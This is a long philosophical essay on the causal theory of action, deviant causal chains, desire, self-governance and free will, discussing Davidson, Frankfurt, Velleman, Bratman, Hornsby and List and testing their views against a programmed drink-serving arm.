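Davidson admits that the last step depends on there being no better candidate. A. I. Melden had suggested that we explain an action by placing it in a wider pattern. For example, a driver approaching a turn knows that he ought to signal and raises his arm, so we understand him as signalling. Davidson replies that this doesn't tell us why the driver raised his arm, since all of it could be true of a driver who was waving to a friend.

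A later proposal identifies a person's reason for acting by what they would have done in other circumstances. Suppose Mary eats asparagus, which is delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it had no taste, but not if it had been bad for her, then she ate it for her health. Some philosophers hold that such facts concern her goals and do not depend on causes. But suppose Larry went to Gus's for a haircut, and would have gone for the soda if he hadn't needed one. The haircut is still the reason he went, even though he would have made the trip anyway. It seems right to say that his desire for soda was only a backup and had no effect, which is a causal description.

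Melden also argued that causes must be logically independent of their effects, whereas a desire to signal is connected with signalling by its meaning. Davidson answered that logical connections depend on how we describe things. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, but the fire still had a cause. Others objected that causes require laws, and there is no law that people who want haircuts go to the barber. Davidson agreed, but replied that we can see a rock break a window without knowing any law about which blows break which windows. He thought some law must cover each case, though it might be stated in terms of physics or neurology rather than wants.

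People can be wrong about which of their reasons moved them. In Davidson's example, someone poisons Charles to save him pain, but also wants him out of the way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a 1977 review by Nisbett and Wilson of experiments in which people gave reasons that could not have been the ones they acted on. Their methods had serious problems, but mistakes of this kind would fit Davidson's theory, because people can be mistaken about which reason moved them only if one of their reasons did.

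### Acting for reasons as functional organisation

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard theory holds that a being can act intentionally if it has "the right functional organization", meaning that its desires, beliefs and intentions would cause the right movements in the right way. The theory doesn't specify what these states are made of, so it suits people who think that a person is a program.

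A program can reproduce the difference between Larry's two reasons. Suppose the mechanical arm's memory contains two entries in favour of tea: the guest has a sore throat, and the hotel has ordered too much tea. The program reads only the entry about the surplus. If we delete that entry, the arm takes coffee, but if we delete the one about the sore throat, it still takes tea. The manager would therefore be wrong to tell the guest that the arm chose tea because of his sore throat.

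Some of Davidson's views make it hard to use him in support of the computing account. He thought that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires, and that no strict laws govern events described in psychological terms. A program, by contrast, consists of exact rules. If he was right, a program could determine every movement of the woman's hand, but we could not translate its rules one by one into statements about what she wants and believes. The power-and-coding claim could still be true, but its defenders could not expect to find a statement like "she prefers tea" in the code.

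### Davidson's climber

Ten years after the first paper, Davidson described a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, and they would have given him a reason for it, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Because of such cases, the standard theory must require that mental states cause an action "in the right way", and its defenders must explain what that way is.

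A causal chain can also become deviant outside the body. In Daniel Bennett's example, a man shoots at his intended victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired the gun intentionally, but he did not kill the victim intentionally. A plausible remedy is to require that events follow the agent's plan, which in this case did not include a stampede. This requirement helps less with the climber, because if he had a plan at all, it was to loosen his hold, which is what happened.

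Alfred Mele suggests that the intention must be the proximate cause of the action, which would rule out cases where nervousness comes between the two. But every intention moves the hand through a long series of events in the brain, nerves and muscles, so we need to know which intermediate events are allowed. Others require the movement to be sensitive to the situation. If the climber had been letting go on purpose, he would have opened his hands differently on a sticky rope, and done something else if he had noticed a latch fastening the rope to him. Harry Frankfurt similarly holds that an agent must guide a movement as it happens, not just start it.

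Sensitivity and guidance are easy to program, since even a homing torpedo corrects its course, but they may not be enough to make a movement an action. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke discussed a neurophysiologist who detects what a patient intends and stimulates the patient's nerves to produce matching movements. However sensitive these movements are to the patient's intentions, it is doubtful that the patient is the one making them. We could exclude causal chains that pass through somebody else's decisions, but then we would be using the idea of an agent's decision to explain what it is to act.

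Some philosophers look to psychology for the missing condition, perhaps in attention or the detailed control of muscles. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action. Ferrero (2008), in *Action*, reports that many people consider the problem unresolved or even unsolvable, and Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum know of no agreed solution. They add that rival theories may have similar difficulties, so the problem is not yet a reason to prefer a rival.

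The problem looks easier for a machine whose program we know. Suppose the 8 that the arm stores for fresh coffee overloads a circuit, so that the arm jerks sideways and tips coffee into the cup. The stored value caused the arm to serve coffee, but not through the comparison that the instructions prescribe. If a person is a program, perhaps the right way for a reason to cause her action is likewise the way her program prescribes. But to apply this to the climber, we would have to know whether his trembling is part of his program or a fault in it. The arm's engineers can tell us what they meant the circuit to do, but nobody wrote specifications for the climber, and natural selection may well have favoured the effects of fear on the hands.

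### The radio man and the saucer of mud

Quinn's man with the radios raises a different difficulty, because nothing has gone wrong with the causal chain. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, fill in the details. The man will enter a room because he believes that there are radios inside, but not if he believes that someone has wired them to explosives. So his behaviour isn't a reflex. He does what he believes will get radios turned on, which is all that some theories require for a desire. Yet he sees nothing good in a radio's being on. We can set out Quinn's argument that he has no reason to turn one on like this:

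1. The man's state combines with his beliefs to cause him to turn on radios, as a desire is supposed to.
2. The state is nothing more than a disposition to do this.
3. The state does not make turning on a radio worth doing, even slightly, from his point of view.
4. To explain an action by the agent's reason, we must show what made it worth doing from the agent's point of view.
5. So a bare disposition can explain what someone does without supplying a reason for which they do it.

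If the argument works, such a disposition explains what causes an action but not the reason for it. The third premise is the most open to dispute, and Quinn relies mainly on our finding it obvious. Smithies and Weiss support it by asking what the man could conclude if he stopped to think. He doesn't enjoy turning on radios, nobody benefits from it, and the fact that he keeps doing it doesn't count in its favour. He has to learn about his disposition by watching himself, much as the side module had to learn about the blue-minimizing robot.

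This relies on their principle that people have a reason only if it would be rational for them to believe, on reflection, that they have it. The principle seems to leave dogs and babies without reasons, because they can't reflect like this. Smithies and Weiss answer that evidence can make a belief rational even for someone who can't form it. Dr Watson has all the evidence about the murderer that Sherlock Holmes has, but only Holmes can work out who it was. This answer is harder to apply to a dog, which has no idea of what a reason is, but the radio man does have that idea.

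Elizabeth Anscombe had made a related point in *Intention* (1957), which Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, describes as an account of doing something on purpose. She held that an action is intentional if we can ask "Why?" about it in the sense of asking for a reason. Her main example is a man moving his arm up and down. He moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to supply a house with poisoned water, and supplies the water to kill the people inside, who stand in the way of a better world. Each answer to "Why?" gives a wider purpose, and the questions can end when an answer shows what he finds desirable.

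Anscombe then imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for any purpose. People who took him seriously would try to find out what he saw in it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol, or feels delightful, or he would like to have something to call his own. Anscombe would accept any of these answers, so she was not asking for a good reason. But if he rejected every suggestion, she thought we would no longer understand what he meant by saying that he wanted it. Quinn made a weaker claim, that the radio man's state gives him no reason, and left open whether the man has a desire.

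If we ask Anscombe's question about the arm, the answer is that it reached for the teapot because tea had the higher expected value, partly because someone stored a 5 for hot tea. The stored 5 is a fact about the arm's memory, not something good about tea, whereas the woman's answer, "It's fresh", is about the tea. An engineer could add "fresh" to the arm's records and link it to a higher score, but radio man could also have a rule that favours newer radios and still see nothing good in turning one on.

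Quinn's example is awkward for Davidson, who held that a reason both causes an action and justifies it in a thin sense, by showing that there was something to be said for it from the agent's point of view. But he counted urges among the pro attitudes, including a man's lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, which the man never thinks is worth doing, even when he gives in. If any urge can provide a reason, the radio man acts for a reason even though he sees nothing to be said for his action. Davidson therefore has to either give up the claim that reasons justify actions even in this thin sense or say what an urge must involve besides its effects on behaviour.

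### Can a functionalist answer Quinn?

A functionalist can deny that the radio man has a desire, because a desire has many more causes and effects than his state. Davidson wrote that we can't define desires by the actions they give reasons for, since they also show in feelings and in other actions. Suppose the man plans his walks to pass electrical shops, daydreams about radios, and is miserable when he finds one with a flat battery. We would then see him as an eccentric enthusiast and be more inclined to say that he wants radios to be on.

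The daydreams and the misery seem more important than the walks. If his walks are just one more thing he finds himself disposed to do, he has a larger compulsion and no better reason. Michael Smith says the man lacks a disposition to like it when radios are on. Smithies and Weiss prefer to say he doesn't feel attracted to turning them on, because attraction and enjoyment don't always go together. Someone may look forward to retirement and then be bored by it. They also distinguish attraction from compulsion, since a person can feel an irresistible urge to vomit without finding the prospect at all appealing.

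Quinn thought the man would have a reason to turn on radios only if he believed that doing so led to something good. Smithies and Weiss object that a hungry baby has a reason to seek food without any beliefs about value. They also think that an irrational belief in the value of radios would give the man no reason to turn them on. Their account makes feelings essential, so a functionalist who adopts it must either explain feelings by their causal role or admit that causal role is not a complete explanation.

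Smithies and Weiss also argue against functionalists who follow David Lewis and define desire by its place in common-sense psychology. People ordinarily assume that desires give reasons as well as cause behaviour, so Smithies and Weiss think a definition of desire should not keep the causal role and drop the reasons. This objection is fair, but it depends on what ordinary people assume, and ordinary people also say that a smoker wants a cigarette he sees no point in smoking. Lewis's method also allows a few common-sense platitudes to be false, as long as most of the theory is true of something.

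Other philosophers deny that desires have to present anything as good. In *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) call the opposite view, known as the guise of the good, one of several dogmas about desire. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker's chapter in the same book is subtitled "Why We Need Not Value What We Want". On this view, Anscombe's man might really want his mud. Suppose he turns down clay, refuses a bowl, and walks to the river in the rain to fill a saucer with mud. We would probably believe that he wants it and wonder what is wrong with him. His desire would explain the walk, but it wouldn't help us see why anyone should take it.

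Some followers of Hume accept this consequence. They hold that action requires desire, but not that desires justify what they cause. They can say that the radio man has a desire but no reason, and that Quinn has refuted only a theory about what people ought to do. Other Humeans believe that every desire provides some reason, however weak. They could say that the radio man has a reason, and that we deny it because it is too slight to mention. Smithies and Weiss use the same idea to argue that a felt desire to drink paint is a reason to drink it, but one that the danger of poisoning outweighs. The idea is less convincing for the radio man, because even a tiny reason should make turning on a radio sensible when doing so has no downside, and it still seems pointless.

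The first Humean reply helps defenders of the power-and-coding claim most, because it lets a program explain an action without justifying it. But it doesn't fully answer Quinn's example. We can say that the woman's reason for taking tea was bad, or that it rested on a mistake about the coffee, and still see what attracted her to the tea. The radio man cannot offer even a bad reason. To capture that difference, a program would need states that represent some feature of the tea as counting in its favour, in addition to a number that moves the arm.

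### Korsgaard on stepping back from an impulse

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks a person also needs to be able to question an impulse. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that other animals act on their desires without thinking about them. People can notice a desire, step back from it, and ask whether it is a reason to act. The strength of the desire can't answer that question, because they are asking whether the desire should count at all. On her account, a desire becomes a reason when the person endorses it on reflection. If the radio man could step back from his urge, he would presumably conclude that it gave him no reason to act.

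Suppose the hotel adds a review routine to the arm, so that it looks up why a stored value is there before acting on it. The arm finds that tea has a high value because of the surplus, checks the stockroom, finds the surplus gone, and lowers the value. It has examined the grounds for a goal and dropped the goal when those grounds disappeared, which neither the radio man nor the blue-minimizing robot can do. When coffee outscored tea, by contrast, the arm simply let a stronger impulse defeat a weaker one.

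An obvious objection is that the routine never reviews the hotel's interests. A programmer could add such a review, but it would need some other standard. People face the same regress. Korsgaard says that they judge their impulses by their conceptions of themselves, for example as a mother or a citizen, and that they can question these conceptions too. She thinks this questioning finally leads them to value their own humanity, because they could not act for any reason without valuing themselves as beings who need reasons. Many philosophers reject that last step. If they are right, people may also stop at standards they happen to have, and the objection would apply to them as much as to the arm.

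The radio man example suggests a better test, which is whether a review responds to something that could count for or against the action. Suppose he also becomes disposed to approve of any plan that involves turning on a radio. He now stops in front of each set, asks himself whether he should turn it on, and always answers yes. This adds a step to the mechanism but gives him no more reason than he had before. The arm's routine passes the test, since its verdict depends on the stock of tea, but the surplus counts in favour of tea only from the hotel's point of view. A routine that checked whether another hour of pouring would damage the arm's own motor would come closer to giving the arm a reason of its own, if damage can be bad for an arm.

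Korsgaard would probably say that this still treats the question from the outside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her among philosophers who think that we can understand agency only from the practical standpoint of someone deciding what to do. If a scientist shows the woman a printout predicting that she will approve of the tea, she still has to decide whether to drink it, and the printout isn't a reason to drink it. Critics find this approach unsatisfying because it leaves unexplained how anyone controls their actions in a world where every movement has a cause. Asking herself what to do would be pointless if it didn't affect what her hand does. Her asking must therefore be one of the causes of her action, even if she can't decide what to do by looking up those causes.

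## Where is the person in the causal story?

The man who is trying to give up coffee has reached for a cup, and he says that the craving did it, not him. On the standard theory of action, he did it intentionally, because his hand moved as a result of his desire for relief and his belief that coffee would bring it, without any of the climber's trembling. Some philosophers think this theory leaves the man out, and that the problem isn't limited to cravings. If a desire and a belief cause a hand to move, there seems to be nothing left for the person to do. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent.

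Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, begins with someone who reaches for a cup and ends up with it in her hand. Three things look like causes of this result: the woman, her wanting the cup, and the firing of neurons in her motor cortex. The simplest version of the argument needs two premises:

1. When someone acts, she causes the result of her action.
2. If her mental states cause the result, she does not.

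One argument holds that if a woman's desire for a cup put it in her hand, then she did not put it there herself. A. I. Melden accepted this argument in 1961 and wrote that an agent whose desires caused his behaviour would be "a helpless victim of all that occurs in and to him".

The second premise is hard to believe. If we accept it, we should probably also accept that the neurons leave no causal role for her wanting. Alvin Goldman, who defended a causal theory of action, held that a person and her wants can both cause what she does. We can say without any sense of contradiction that a flood destroyed a bridge and that the pressure of water on its middle pier destroyed it. Similarly, we can say that the mechanical arm moved the teapot and that the higher stored number moved it.

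### Velleman's argument from disowned motives

David Velleman's *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992) contains a more persuasive argument. Velleman agrees that when a person causes something, this must consist in states and events inside her causing it. He thinks the standard theory has picked the wrong ones. In *Agency and Alienation*, the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby lists the cases that worry him. One is an addict who injects heroin although she knows it would be better to resist. Another is someone who offends a friend and realises afterwards that "it was my resentment speaking". The argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also summarises, goes roughly like this:

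1. The addict's desire and belief cause her to inject the drug, and they make sense of her doing so. Her behaviour therefore meets the standard theory's conditions.
2. She disowns the desire, and does not fully take part in what it makes her do.
3. A person could disown any ordinary motive in this way.
4. So when someone does take part fully, this can't consist only in ordinary motives causing her behaviour.
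5. The missing element is not the person herself as an extra, irreducible kind of cause.
6. It must therefore be a mental state that does the person's job, and one that she cannot disown.

The fourth step is open to question. Perhaps people take part fully in their actions whenever they have not disowned their motives, just as a car on a hill needs no extra part to roll once the handbrake is off. Velleman could answer that disowning a motive is itself something a person does, so we still have to identify which of her states does it.

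### Frankfurt's three addicts

Harry Frankfurt had already tried to explain what disowning a desire involves, in a 1971 essay reprinted in Gary Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act. People also have second-order desires, desires about their desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts may want to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients better. He doesn't want to take the drug, so he doesn't want the craving to become his will. Someone who does want a particular desire to be his will has what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

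Frankfurt thinks only creatures with second-order volitions are persons. He calls other creatures with desires wantons, including young children and any animals that lack such volitions. He illustrates the difference with three addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his craving and tries everything he can think of to resist it. The wanton addict may feel pulled both ways, but he doesn't care which desire wins. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Only the unwilling addict can say that a force other than his own made him take the drug.

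Frankfurt allows that a wanton might reason very well about how to get what he wants, while never considering whether to want it. More computing power alone would therefore not make him a person. The breakfast arm is at most a wanton. It compares drinks, but nothing in its program concerns which numbers it should use to compare them.

We could add something that does. Suppose a program contains a craving that pulls towards coffee with a strength of 5, and a wish to give up coffee that pulls towards tea with a strength of 4. It takes coffee. Now we add an entry about these two entries, which supports the wish to give up coffee whenever the two conflict:

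- With a strength of 2, the new entry brings the total for tea to 6, and the program takes tea.
- With a strength of 0.5, it brings the total to only 4.5. The program takes coffee, although it has an entry against being moved by the craving. This is the position of the unwilling addict.
- If we delete the entry, we have the wanton addict.
- If we make the entry support the craving, we have the willing addict.

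Frankfurt's persons and wantons therefore differ in organisation, and a short piece of code can copy that difference. This does not show that the program is a person. If the number 5 in the program is not a desire, then an entry about that number is not a desire about a desire. But anyone who denies that the 5 is a desire would make the same objection to the arm's preference for tea, so Frankfurt's extra level of desire adds no new difficulty.

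### Watson's objection

In *Free Agency*, a 1975 reply to Frankfurt in the same anthology, Watson asks whether someone could be a wanton about his second-order desires. He argues that second-order volitions are "themselves simply desires", so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of contenders. In the program, the entry with a strength of 2 just adds weight to one side. If the man can disown a craving, he can also disown his wish to be free of it, perhaps because he suspects that the wish comes from vanity. A third-order desire would raise the same problem.

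Frankfurt saw that the orders of desire could go on without end. He answered that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no further question needs an answer. Watson thinks this either stops the series arbitrarily or concedes that what matters is commitment, not the number of orders. A person can also commit directly to a course of action. When people deliberate, they mostly ask what is worth doing, without first asking which of their desires they want to act on.

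Watson's account distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. In his examples, a woman feels a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath, and a losing squash player wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Neither sees any value in doing so, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. A person has a valuational system, which together with her beliefs produces judgements about what to do, and a motivational system, which moves her to act. She acts unfreely when the motivational system moves her against her judgement.

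A programmer could store the two systems as separate tables, one for what is worth doing and one for how strongly each option pulls. It is harder to say what makes the first table a list of values rather than a second list of pulls. Watson answers that our values are the aims and principles we would set out, when calm and honest with ourselves, as part of a good and defensible life. We can question some of them only by relying on others, so anyone who rejected them all at once would have no point of view left from which to reject anything.

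Speaks (2004), in *Velleman's self-referential theory of action*, reports Velleman's objection that we can be alienated from our values too. Watson has a reply. He describes someone who was brought up to think that divorce is always wrong and still feels an aversion to it after ceasing to see any justification for staying married, and he says that this person no longer values avoiding divorce. This protects the theory, because if a principle stops being one of my values as soon as I disown it, then of course I can't disown my values. But it doesn't explain what disowning is.

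Watson also admits that neither his account nor Frankfurt's deals with indoctrination. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions from birth, might act on exactly the desires they want to act on.

### The desire to act in accordance with reasons

Velleman proposes that the state nobody can disown is the desire to act in accordance with reasons. If the man giving up coffee tried to disown this desire, he would have to ask whether he had good reason to be rid of it, and in asking he would already be acting on it. Speaks explains that Velleman wants a motive that is never reviewed because it drives the reviewing. If the man suppressed this desire altogether, he would no longer be an agent.

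This desire works by supporting other motives. In the program, we could replace Frankfurt's entry with a routine that finds the option with the best reasons behind it and adds 2 to it. While the man believes coffee is keeping him awake at night, the routine adds 2 to tea. If he finds out that his neighbour's dog was waking him, the routine moves the 2 to coffee. Frankfurt's entry would keep supporting tea until someone changed it.

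The routine depends on another part of the program to identify the best reasons, and most of the difficulty lies there. A programmer could have that part count considerations or weigh them by fixed rules, but it might then label something a reason when nothing about it recommends the action, which is the doubt Quinn's radio man raised. On Speaks's reading of Velleman, a reason is a consideration that makes an action intelligible to the person who performs it, so the desire is to do what makes sense to oneself. This seems easier to program, because the system only has to compare a possible action with its picture of itself. But it has an awkward result, since a man who has repeatedly given up coffee and gone back to it may find that another relapse makes sense to him, and he would then have a reason to relapse.

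Speaks thinks Velleman conflates two desires. The first is to act for some reason or other. Perhaps nobody could lose that desire and remain an agent, but it doesn't help anyone choose between tea and coffee when there are reasons for each. The second is to act for the best reasons. That desire would help with the choice, but many people lose it and still act.

The professor with auto-activation deficit, who said that he did things just because he ought to, bears on Velleman's view. A concern for reasons seems to have been nearly his only remaining motive, and he did almost nothing. We might expect this if the desire to act in accordance with reasons mostly adds its weight to other motives, because he had few others for it to support. But it is harder to see him as fully an agent.

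### Bratman's policies

Michael Bratman, whose work on plans influenced belief-desire-intention programs, agrees with Velleman that the standard theory leaves out self-government, but he doesn't think the missing state must be one that nobody can disown. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he argues that adult human beings reflect on their motives, make plans and policies in advance, and see themselves as agents who persist through time and complete long projects. He combines these three features in what he calls self-governing policies.

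*Agency and Actions* (Hornsby, 2004) describes the general form, in which the person has a policy of treating some desired end as a source of reasons when she deliberates, and of doing so because of this very policy. A policy can also rule a motive out. The man might decide on Monday that his craving for coffee will not count as a reason. On Tuesday he smells coffee in the corridor and wants some as much as ever, but he gives the craving no weight when he thinks about what to drink. On Saturday he buys only tea. The policy connects his decision, his refusal and his shopping.

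Bratman thinks such a policy can represent the person's own standpoint because it helps organize her life over time and determines which of her desires count as justifying reasons. This gives him a better answer to Watson than Frankfurt had. The policy removes the craving from deliberation rather than outweighing it. In the program, this takes the 5 out of the comparison, so the 4 wins without being increased. The man can later reconsider the policy and drop it.

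A self-governing policy is probably the easiest of the structures to program. Bratman had already helped to design a filter that removes options that conflict with a system's plans, and the policy would remove reasons in much the same way. The program would have to store the policy and apply it each day without recalculating everything. It could relapse if the craving had a route to the motor that bypassed the comparison.

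But Bratman's answer also has a weakness, which the program illustrates. Suppose a technician adds the policy overnight, and it then organises everything the program does about drinks for years. If holding behaviour together over time were enough to make a policy the system's own, this one would soon qualify. Some people will accept that, since children also grow into rules that their parents gave them. Others will say that a person must have adopted the policy, and adopting a policy is itself something an agent does.

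Hornsby doubts that ordinary people have policies of this kind. When we call someone considerate, we don't mean that she has a policy of treating other people's feelings as reasons, and of doing so because of that policy. If she has any policy, it is probably just to be considerate. She also doesn't govern herself only while a policy is in effect. Someone who puts on her coat, leaves the office and buys a newspaper on the way to the bus is not expressing her deepest commitments, but her actions are not defective.

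### Mele: the agent is the human being

Alfred Mele thinks it was a mistake to look for a mental state that could play the part of the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that agents deliberate, decide and act, and a desire can do none of these. In his view, the agent is a human being who acts. He also rejects the second step of Velleman's argument. He holds that the addict who hates her craving does take part when she injects the drug, though in a defective way. The standard theory is meant to explain what makes her behaviour intentional, and he thinks it does. It was never meant to describe self-control or wholeheartedness, which need their own accounts.

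This fits what we would say about the woman at breakfast. If she reaches for coffee after promising herself tea, she may blame herself, which would make little sense if a spasm had moved her hand. The man who blames his craving is describing a real conflict, but he himself found the cup, filled it and added the milk.

Mele's reply also simplifies matters for the power-and-coding claim, because the agent would be the whole working system and we would no longer have to find one line of the program that is the agent. Frankfurt's, Watson's and Bratman's structures can then describe how well a system governs itself, and a system could have them to varying degrees. Mele can answer the objection that this makes agency too easy to attain by saying that the standard theory would apply to an arm only if it had real desires and beliefs.

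### Hornsby: no added state would help

Hornsby agrees with Mele that the agent is a human being, and that no single mental state marks out action at its best. But she concludes, much more radically, that we should discard the standard theory. In her view, the theory leaves people out altogether, and adding a further state to it would be "too little too late". It would be too little because only a full-sized human being can act, and too late because the person was already involved in everything that led up to the action.

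One of Hornsby's arguments concerns things people do without moving. A woman lets the telephone ring because she doesn't want to be disturbed. She does this intentionally, but her letting it ring isn't a movement of her body. In another example, someone spoils a show to take revenge on the producer. She might put a sleeping tablet in the leading performer's drink, or she might just not turn up. Either way, the explanation is that she wanted revenge. Hornsby infers that we are explaining why a person did something, not why a movement occurred.

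She is right that "actions are bodily movements" is a poor definition, but a computing account doesn't need it. If the arm leaves both drinks alone because neither scores above 2, its program explains this the same way it explains pouring.

Her other argument starts from a remark by Hume. Anatomists had found that when we move a limb, we first affect muscles, nerves and "animal spirits", the fluid then believed to run through the nerves. Hume concluded that we have no power to move our limbs, only a power to move these spirits. Hornsby thinks he reached this plainly false conclusion because he was looking inside the skull, where nothing could raise an arm. Modern science would not have corrected his mistake. She imagines Jane, who learns everything about the nerve signals behind an arm movement from an account that never mentions the organism they belong to. Jane can use this account to explain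 how the arm came to rise, but not to identify anyone who raised it.

But Jane would have the same difficulty with the breakfast arm. If she studied a complete record of its voltages without learning that they belonged to a machine beside a teapot, she would not find anything serving tea. She would have to look at the machine in the room. A description can include all the facts that make something true without mentioning it, so someone who holds the power-and-coding claim can take Hornsby's advice about where to look for the agent and still say that the whole system acts as it does because of its program.

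Velleman asked how mental states and events could add up to a person's causing something, and Hornsby answers that they cannot. On her account, someone raises her arm intentionally when she tries to raise it, exercises her capacity to raise it in doing so, and the arm rises because she tries. Hornsby admits that this is circular as a definition, since it mentions a person's capacity to raise her arm. She thinks we can't do better, because that capacity belongs to the human being and we won't find it by listing her inner states. If she is right, giving a robot arm second-order entries, a table of values, a routine for weighing reasons and a policy that lasts for years would only add to the things that happen inside it.

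The disagreement is therefore about whether a system's organisation could give it such a capacity. Functionalists think it could, and Hornsby's examples don't rule that out. But the examples show why a list of causes can leave out what we want to know about the addict. Hornsby finds it odd to say that the standard theory is adequate for people who lack self-control but not for everyone else. We understand the addict's failure only because we think of her as someone who has, or might have had, the capacity to resist.

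## Can a system that follows a program choose?

Dietrich thinks that neither people nor computers make decisions. On this view, if people are computing systems, it is wrong to say that an addict with the capacity to resist had two options and took one.

### Dietrich's argument against decisions

Dietrich describes an afternoon when he could either work on his paper or watch football on television. Football would be more fun, but he has promised the paper to other people and owes it to his own career. He weighs these reasons and finds that his duties outweigh his desire for fun. On the ordinary view, he still hasn't decided. He has to exercise his will and choose to work, or he will go on sitting in front of his monitor without typing anything.

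A program doesn't have this last step. It has a branching instruction, such as "if duties outweigh the desire for fun, work on the paper; otherwise, watch football". His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To make a decision, in the ordinary sense, is to select willfully among alternatives.
2. If people are computing systems, their procedures and their initial state determine what they do, apart from random events.
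3. Once a branching instruction has produced its result, the next procedure runs automatically.
4. The will therefore has nothing to do, and nobody makes decisions in the ordinary sense.

An obvious objection is that some decisions take an effort of will. Dietrich replies that two goals may interfere with the test meant to decide between them. Suppose his duties have a weight of 6 and his desire for fun has a weight of 5. Whenever duty is ahead, the football goal lowers duty's weight by 2 and reruns the test. Whenever duty is behind, the work goal raises duty's weight by 2 and reruns the test. Duty's weight alternates between 6 and 4 until an emergency procedure detects that the test has run more than a million times and perhaps flips a coin. Dietrich suggests that someone in this condition would say he had agonised over the decision and finally exercised his will.

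Some cases of brain damage give some support to the ordinary view that weighing the options is not enough to make a person act. The professor with auto-activation deficit sat much as Dietrich imagines a man without a will would, and KD responded to money again after taking L-DOPA. But if a drug can restore the step from judging an option best to acting on it, that step is probably a physical process in the brain, and a programmer could include something similar, such as a separate instruction that starts the motor and sometimes fails.

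Someone could therefore accept Dietrich's account of the mechanism and say that it explains decisions, as physics explains rainbows. Dietrich expects this reply and suspects that people would not accept any scientifically respectable version of the will as the real thing. He may be right about some people, but others only want to know whether they could have done otherwise.

### Three conditions for free will

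According to the blog Computational Complexity (2005), a chess program shows that a deterministic system can have options. The computer could move its pawn to king four, in the sense that the rules allow it. But this standard for having options is too low. A program that resigns on its first move has the same legal options as one that plays well, because the options come from the rules of chess.

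The philosopher Christian List asks for more. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, he proposes three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient:

1. Intentional agency: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it has more than one course of action open to it.
3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

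List thinks a computer could meet all three conditions. For the first, he relies on the success of the intentional stance. To explain what an agent does, we usually ask why it did one thing and not another, such as why a driverless car drove through a junction instead of stopping. List thinks this kind of explanation makes sense only if we suppose the agent could have done either.

He uses two tests for causal control. A mental state makes the difference to an action if the agent would not have acted that way without the state, and would have acted that way in similar circumstances with it. When the mechanical arm takes tea, tea's higher expected value passes both tests. The arm would not have taken tea if tea had not had a higher expected value than coffee, and it would have taken tea again in similar conditions if tea still had the higher value. The exact voltage in the arm's memory fails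 the first test, because with a slightly different voltage the arm would still have stored the same value and taken tea. So the ranking of tea above coffee makes the difference, although some voltage must always realise it.

List still doesn't attribute free will to a thermostat or a simple chess computer. We can describe the chess computer equally well without mentioning choices, as a device that matches each position with a move. The same goes for the arm. He would take a different view of an AI system too complex for such a description to be practical.

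This restriction is awkward, since a system shouldn't gain the ability to choose just because we find its workings hard to follow. List can answer that our need to describe a system as an agent is only evidence that it has a real capacity to choose, much as needing electrons in our explanations is evidence that electrons exist. But then a simple system might have the capacity even though we can explain it without mentioning choices, so we would still need to know what the arm lacks.

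In List's view, being predictable doesn't prevent a system from choosing. He dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order a soft drink in a restaurant, but he still chooses it.

### Possible for the body and possible for the person

The second condition seems to exclude any deterministic system, meaning one whose present state allows only one future. *Agential possibilities* (List, 2023) discusses Helen Steward's view that agents settle matters that were previously open. When List chose coffee over tea one morning, he settled which he would have. If the early universe had already determined this, he had nothing left to settle. Steward concludes that a deterministic world would contain no agents.

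List replies that what is possible for a system depends on the level at which we describe it. Suppose the woman at breakfast likes both drinks, believes that both are fresh, and has not made up her mind. Her brain could be in either of two physical states that differ only in a few charged particles. Both realise the same psychological state, M.

| Physical state | Psychological state | What must happen next |
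|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | She takes tea |
| 2 | M | She takes coffee |

If we describe her physically, only one drink is possible, because she is certain to take tea in state 1 and coffee in state 2. If we describe her psychologically, both drinks are possible, because M is compatible with either.

List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, defines a history as a sequence of states over time, and calls a system deterministic if any two of its possible histories that agree up to some moment also agree from then on. The woman's two physical histories are (1, tea) and (2, coffee). They differ from the start, so she is deterministic at the physical level. If we replace each physical state with the psychological state it realises, the histories become (M, tea) and (M, coffee). These begin the same way and then diverge, so she is indeterministic at the psychological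 level.

The mathematics is correct, but many people feel that it misses the point. They object that we can call both drinks open to her only because we have left out some detail. If we knew whether she was in state 1 or state 2, we would know which drink she was going to take.

List gives several answers in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*. He argues that indeterminism at the psychological level is a claim about psychological states, so pointing to the physical state only repeats what he has already granted. He also argues that we shouldn't expect to find everything real in physics. Unemployment is real, for example, but it isn't part of quantum mechanics. If the best theories of human behaviour need agents with options, we should accept that people have options, as we accept electrons because physics needs them. Finally, he says there may be no lowest level. He and Marcus Pivato showed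 that a system could consistently have an endless series of alternately deterministic and indeterministic levels, in which case no level would settle whether the system is ultimately deterministic.

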